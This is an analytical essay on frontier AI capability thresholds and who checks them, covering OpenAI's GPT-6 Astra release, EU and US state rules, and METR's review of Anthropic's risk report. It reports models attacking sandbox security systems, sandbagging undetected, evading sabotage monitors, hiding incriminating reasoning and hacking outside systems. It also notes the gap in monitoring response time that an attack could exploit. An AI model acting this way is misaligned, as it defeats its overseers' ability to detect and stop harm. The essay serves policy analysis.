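Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company had to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain that standard, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay criticizing the document, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, says that a developer should stop training a model at the Critical threshold and, ideally, go back to an earlier version.

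OpenAI's actual response took less than four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
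| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

This was a partial halt, because work that met the new security rules could continue. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

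Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. It announced stricter controls along with the warning, so it could argue that it had already met the condition for ending the halt on any work done under them. But it had not published a Critical standard beforehand that outsiders could compare those controls with. In August it promised to revise the framework, and on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, it was still writing rules for safety documentation during training. The company was therefore still deciding on the standard while judging whether its own model met it.

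The threshold was only one reason for the pauses. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. The threshold most clearly affected monitoring. After the 7 August warning, OpenAI extended the monitoring it had introduced after the breach to every internal use of Astra with tools. The warning also led directly to OpenAI pausing work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules.

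### The safeguards that came with Astra

Astra's release had to be safe against two dangers: criminals using the model, and the model doing damage without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards against criminals. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The other layers are meant to catch these cases. Separate filters check conversations, Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and a programme for defenders was to come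 later.

To test the second danger, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. Part of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which is a weakness. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did. When testers told Astra to underperform, it did so undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage exercises. In most of these tests OpenAI told the model to evade detection, so the results show how well it can do so, not how often it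 would try.

The company's own response time also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes of an alert that it is a false alarm. The alert itself can take 30 minutes, so a model could continue for up to an hour after detection. The fastest successful attack in AISI's hardest test took more than five hours, so a pause within an hour would probably interrupt an attack of that size, but a simpler attack could finish before the pause.

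OpenAI concluded that these measures reduced the risk enough for release.

### When a rival releases first

Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI's next model could have weaker safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

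The argument for such a clause is about marginal risk. If criminals can already download an unprotected model that hacks as well as Astra, OpenAI's filters prevent few attacks but still obstruct security staff who want to use Astra for defence. Strict safeguards could then do more harm than good.

Anthropic's current policy has no similar trigger, because its stronger safeguards are only recommendations. Instead, it sets rules for arguing that Anthropic can go ahead because it adds little to the industry's total risk. If Anthropic considers that total risk high and relies partly on this argument, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on the argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,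 must both approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can justify with it.

### How small steps add up

A baseline that includes rivals' models rises with every release. To use invented figures, suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, and every developer follows the rule that it may release a model only if the model raises the current number of attacks by no more than 20%.

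| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Increase over the current level | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company A's first model | 100 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| Company B's model | 120 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| Company A's second model | 144 | 173 | 20% | 73% |

All three releases follow the rule, yet attacks rise by 73%. If the developers had to measure from the original 100, only the first model would pass. Company A also benefits from its own earlier release, which raised the baseline along with Company B's model, so A's second model could add 29 attacks instead of 20.

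OpenAI's third condition would not necessarily prevent this. If a 20% increase does not count as "meaningful", each of the three steps would meet the condition. It would prevent this only if OpenAI added up the increases since some fixed date.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide the harm they cause together. Suppose two companies offer equally good models without safeguards, and criminals use them for 50 extra attacks a year. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other and the number of attacks would stay the same. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds nothing, although the two together cause 50 attacks. Preventing those attacks would require both companies to act.

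A rival's release does not move a threshold with a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. It can still affect what happens next, because OpenAI's clause on rival releases applies to the safeguards required once a model crosses the threshold.

### Do crossings lead to action or to arguments?

Some sceptics think AI companies' red lines fail in a predictable way. People agree in advance that some ability would be alarming, but models acquire it gradually, so there is no clear moment when the line is crossed. By the time anyone objects, the model is in use and people are arguing about whether it really meets the definition.

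One of their examples is autonomous replication, where researchers ended up disagreeing about what counts as a copy. Another is independent action online. Early proposals were to forbid it or supervise it closely, but companies now sell agents that browse the web and run code, and some let users turn off approval requests. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for such agents, exposed more than a million login credentials and the email addresses of over 6,000 owners.

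These sceptics would support red lines that governments enforce. They object to unenforced lines because each time one is crossed without consequences, people become more likely to ignore the next crossing. They fear that eventually even a deadly attack with an AI-designed chemical weapon would seem like just another crossed line. Their opponents reply that weak enforcement should be strengthened, and that a published line at least lets outsiders see when a company ignores or moves it.

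The record of Anthropic and OpenAI supports the sceptics in part.

| Line | What the developer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: autonomous replication, 2024 | Replaced the threshold with a checkpoint | Stronger safeguards no longer automatic |
| Anthropic: known weapons, 2025 | Acted without proof of a crossing | Claude Opus 4 released with stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic: novel weapons, 2026 | Rejected a literal reading, then rewrote the threshold | Claude Opus 4.7 judged not to have crossed |
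| OpenAI: Critical cyberattack, 2026 | Paused some work before confirming the crossing | GPT-6 Astra released with stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic: automated research, 2026 | Reworded the threshold twice, then declared it met | More reporting and security work, but no required halt |

The argument fits the lines for replication and novel weapons well. In both cases, the developer decided that its original wording did not describe the real danger. The developer may have been right, but it revised the lines when the old wording was becoming inconvenient.

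Opus 4 and Astra are partial counterexamples to the sceptics' view, because Anthropic and OpenAI both acted while they were still unsure whether their models had crossed the line. But both companies could build the safeguards and still sell the model. Keeping Anthropic's promise to pause would have meant a much greater sacrifice, and the company withdrew the promise before any model required it to pause.

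The line did not permanently keep a model off the market in any of the five cases. It changed the safeguards and, for Astra, the release timing. Capability thresholds are supposed to work this way, but none of these cases shows a red line in the strict sense, where a company gives up a model because of what it can do. A developer can also rewrite a threshold before its next model arrives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

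## Who sets the lines and who checks them?

A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it, so the public's protection depends on whether anyone else can test the model, see the results and act on them. Governments have tried or proposed several arrangements for such outside checks.

| Arrangement | Who writes the line | Who tests the model | Who sees the results | What follows a breach |
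|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Each developer, within limits | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the regulator may test too | The regulator; the public may get a summary | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Each developer | The developer; Illinois adds independent audits from 2028 | The public sees the framework, with redactions; officials receive incident reports | Fines |
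| US federal review | The federal government, for cyberattacks | The government, if the developer volunteers | The government | No penalty for declining the review |
| White House accord | Nobody | The companies and outside evaluators | Depends on the company | No legal penalty |
| International proposals | Governments, if they agree | Independent checkers, not yet chosen | Not settled | Not settled |

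### The EU supervises lines that developers write

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) gives developers a way to meet the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. Under Measure 4.1, each developer defines acceptable risk for itself, but it must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on capabilities, include at least one tier that its model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. Measure 4.2 allows the developer to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

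For cyberattacks, one developer might define a first tier as the ability to break into a weakly defended network and a second as the ability to break into a well-defended one. It might then decide never to offer the public a model in the second tier. A rival could accept both tiers. The two companies can choose different lines as long as each justifies its choice.

Developers send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary at most. Developers should also have outside evaluators test the model, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed.

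The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU. Because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, the AI Office could argue that a developer's line is too lax even if the developer has kept to it. To win that argument, it would need staff who can tell a lax line from a reasonable one. It gets some outside technical assistance from METR.

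### American states punish broken promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

This makes a published promise more credible, but it also penalizes companies that set stricter limits. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that completes a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, and another promises not to release one that succeeds five or more times. Both then release models that succeed three times. The two models are equally dangerous, but only the first company has broken its promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to loosen its wording.

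A company can also choose which of its promises the law covers. Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote to comply with California law separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily be illegal.

The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

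New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days for these reports. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Both laws cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than that.

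Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, to judge whether a developer tested its model properly, state officials have to rely mostly on the developer's own account, incident reports and whistleblowers.

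Even an annual audit would often come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after suspecting that it had reached Critical. The auditor could still find that the company had broken its rules, which might make it more careful next time.

Congress could replace these laws with weaker or stronger ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.

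### Washington relies on secret tests and voluntary promises

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary federal review of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers can submit their models before release, and the government judges them against classified benchmarks. The review framework is also unpublished.

Under this arrangement the government sets the line itself, which no American state does. But a developer can decline the review, and the public can't find out where the line is or whether a model on sale has crossed it.

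The White House added a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page voluntary pact, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes internal controls, audits and board oversight.

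Neither account mentions a capability threshold. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own procedures, but could not use the accord to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The threshold for that decision would have to come from the company's own framework.

The signatories disagree with some officials about how much the accord achieves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks thought it showed that the companies were accepting responsibility. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

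News from the same day illustrates the weakness of self-policing. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI had noticed the danger but could not make the company act. An outside evaluator without legal authority could have the same problem.

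### Should a threshold be secret?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test itself. If developers could see the tasks, their models might memorise them. A realistic simulation of an attack on a power grid could also let criminals practise. A list of the tasks models already pass could show a hostile government which defences to try first.

Keeping the line secret has greater drawbacks. Suppose the government's secret line for hacking is three successes in ten attempts, and a model from an important defence supplier succeeds four times. If officials raise the line to five, outsiders can't object, because they won't know it moved. They also can't compare how two companies are treated, or argue that the line should never have been set at three.

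Publication also helps people find mistakes. AISI disclosed that a configuration error had made its Zero Energy network easier to attack than intended, so readers could allow for this when judging the results. If a classified test has a similar error, only people with clearance can find it.

Defenders of secret lines can reply that a developer that knows where the line is will aim just below it. If the line is three successes in ten attempts, the developer might stop improving the model's tools once the model succeeds twice. This is a real danger when developers run the tests themselves, but it matters less when the government runs them, because the government can keep improving the tools where the developer stopped. A developer that submits several models will also work out roughly where a secret line is from the government's responses, while the public still won't know.

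The government could publish the ability it is testing for, the strength of the defences, the computing budget and the success rate that counts as crossing the line, while keeping the test tasks secret. Examination boards similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

If even the line has to stay secret for a time, officials could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that contains it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone alters a word. When the government released the document, anyone could check that it was the original. This would discourage officials from moving the line quietly, but the check would come too late to influence the model releases that the line applied to.

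### What an outside checker needs

A checker who tests the public version of a model learns mainly how well its filters work. To find out whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the checker needs a version without safeguards, as AISI had for both Astra models. The model's written reasoning is also useful, because it may show that the model recognised the test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR had access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

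The checker also needs enough computing, time and staff to find the limit of what the model can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks, which takes staff time as well as computing. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on an open-ended research task.

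Checkers need the test records because a score doesn't show how the company obtained it. If a model scores 20%, it may lack the skill, or its software may have crashed in most of the attempts. The checker can tell which only by reading the full record, including attempts the company chose not to report.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September shows how far a checker can depend on the developer. METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If Anthropic had elicited the model's abilities poorly, many of the 212 scores could have been too low for the same reason, so having many benchmarks protects less against underestimating the model than it seems to.

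Finally, the checker needs the right to publish. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, 86% of them favourable instead of 60%, which gives a false impression even if every published review is honest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR had only part of this access when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One section of the report covers the risk that a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of security incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks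 during internal tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with a chain of claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
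- If a model has a known fault, or one that appears only in certain situations, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic is less confident about general misalignment that it has not noticed, and considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the first two claims. These are also the hardest to test, because a model that hides its abilities or aims may also hide them during testing.

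METR published its assessment on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

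A conclusion that depends on models' limited capability gets weaker as models improve. By 10 November, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and disclosed that its threshold for automated research had been met. METR's agreement about the July models doesn't apply to later ones. Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment and monitoring to justify the same rating for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

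Anthropic withheld some evidence from the public version of its report. METR saw the withheld examples, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could correct the impression the public version gave, but outsiders still can't examine the examples and judge for themselves.

The public version did disclose some failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. It also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

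The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the company had left something out. METR had deeper access for its separate assessment of automated research at Anthropic.

In an earlier review, in May, METR accepted the "very low" rating in Anthropic's February report on automated research, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so a review can improve a company's evidence even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

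Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none of the changes affected its conclusions. Anthropic's restraint supports the credibility of this review. It is weaker evidence of how the company would use a veto if a reviewer found high risk shortly before a model's release, when the pressure to block the review would be much greater.

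### Can METR check Anthropic?

Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's newer work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But the company can't veto their conclusions, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

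| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Could redact, or leave the pilot without public notice, but did not have to approve the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mostly Anthropic's data, plus ten business days of testing | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's final approval |
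| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Access similar to an employee's | Can redact, but cannot veto conclusions |

A company with the right to redact an assessment can hide nearly as much as one with a veto if nobody knows it has redacted anything. METR was free to disclose the redactions in its assessment of automated research, so readers could lower their confidence accordingly.

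Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

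By Anthropic's own standard, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but AI companies give it the access and free model use it needs for its research. If Anthropic withdrew this support, METR would lose resources for its wider research as well as the assessment work.

METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank's supervisor, METR can be dismissed by the company it reviews, and it can't delay a release or fine anyone. Its findings change a company's behaviour only if the company, its customers or a government acts on them.

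Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would reduce its dependence on METR's judgement, although a company that chooses all its evaluators can still avoid the toughest ones. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stresses that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

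A law could solve the problem of authority by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw. Among the American states, Illinois will come closest to this when its audits begin. The European Commission can already send experts to test a model even if the developer objects.

### Progress towards an international agreement

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still urging countries to accept the more basic principle that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

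Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, after the Global Call's deadline. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. None of these is a capability red line. A government could promise human oversight and still allow companies to build a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

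The compact could still make a later red line easier to enforce. If countries agreed to disclose incidents and admit independent checkers, they would already have some of what they need to verify a limit on capabilities. But they might treat the principles as a substitute for that harder agreement. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) also reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. If the negotiations take years, Britain could have no binding lines, international or domestic, in the meantime.

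Any agreement would be much weaker without the United States and China, which produce most leading models. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted an agreement. An inspector needs the model without its safeguards, the version each country would least want the other to have. The governments could agree on a test and let each country's institute run it, but each would have to trust the other's results. Foreign inspectors could also watch the test on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the weights. They would still need a way to confirm that the company had not substituted a weaker model for the one its researchers use.
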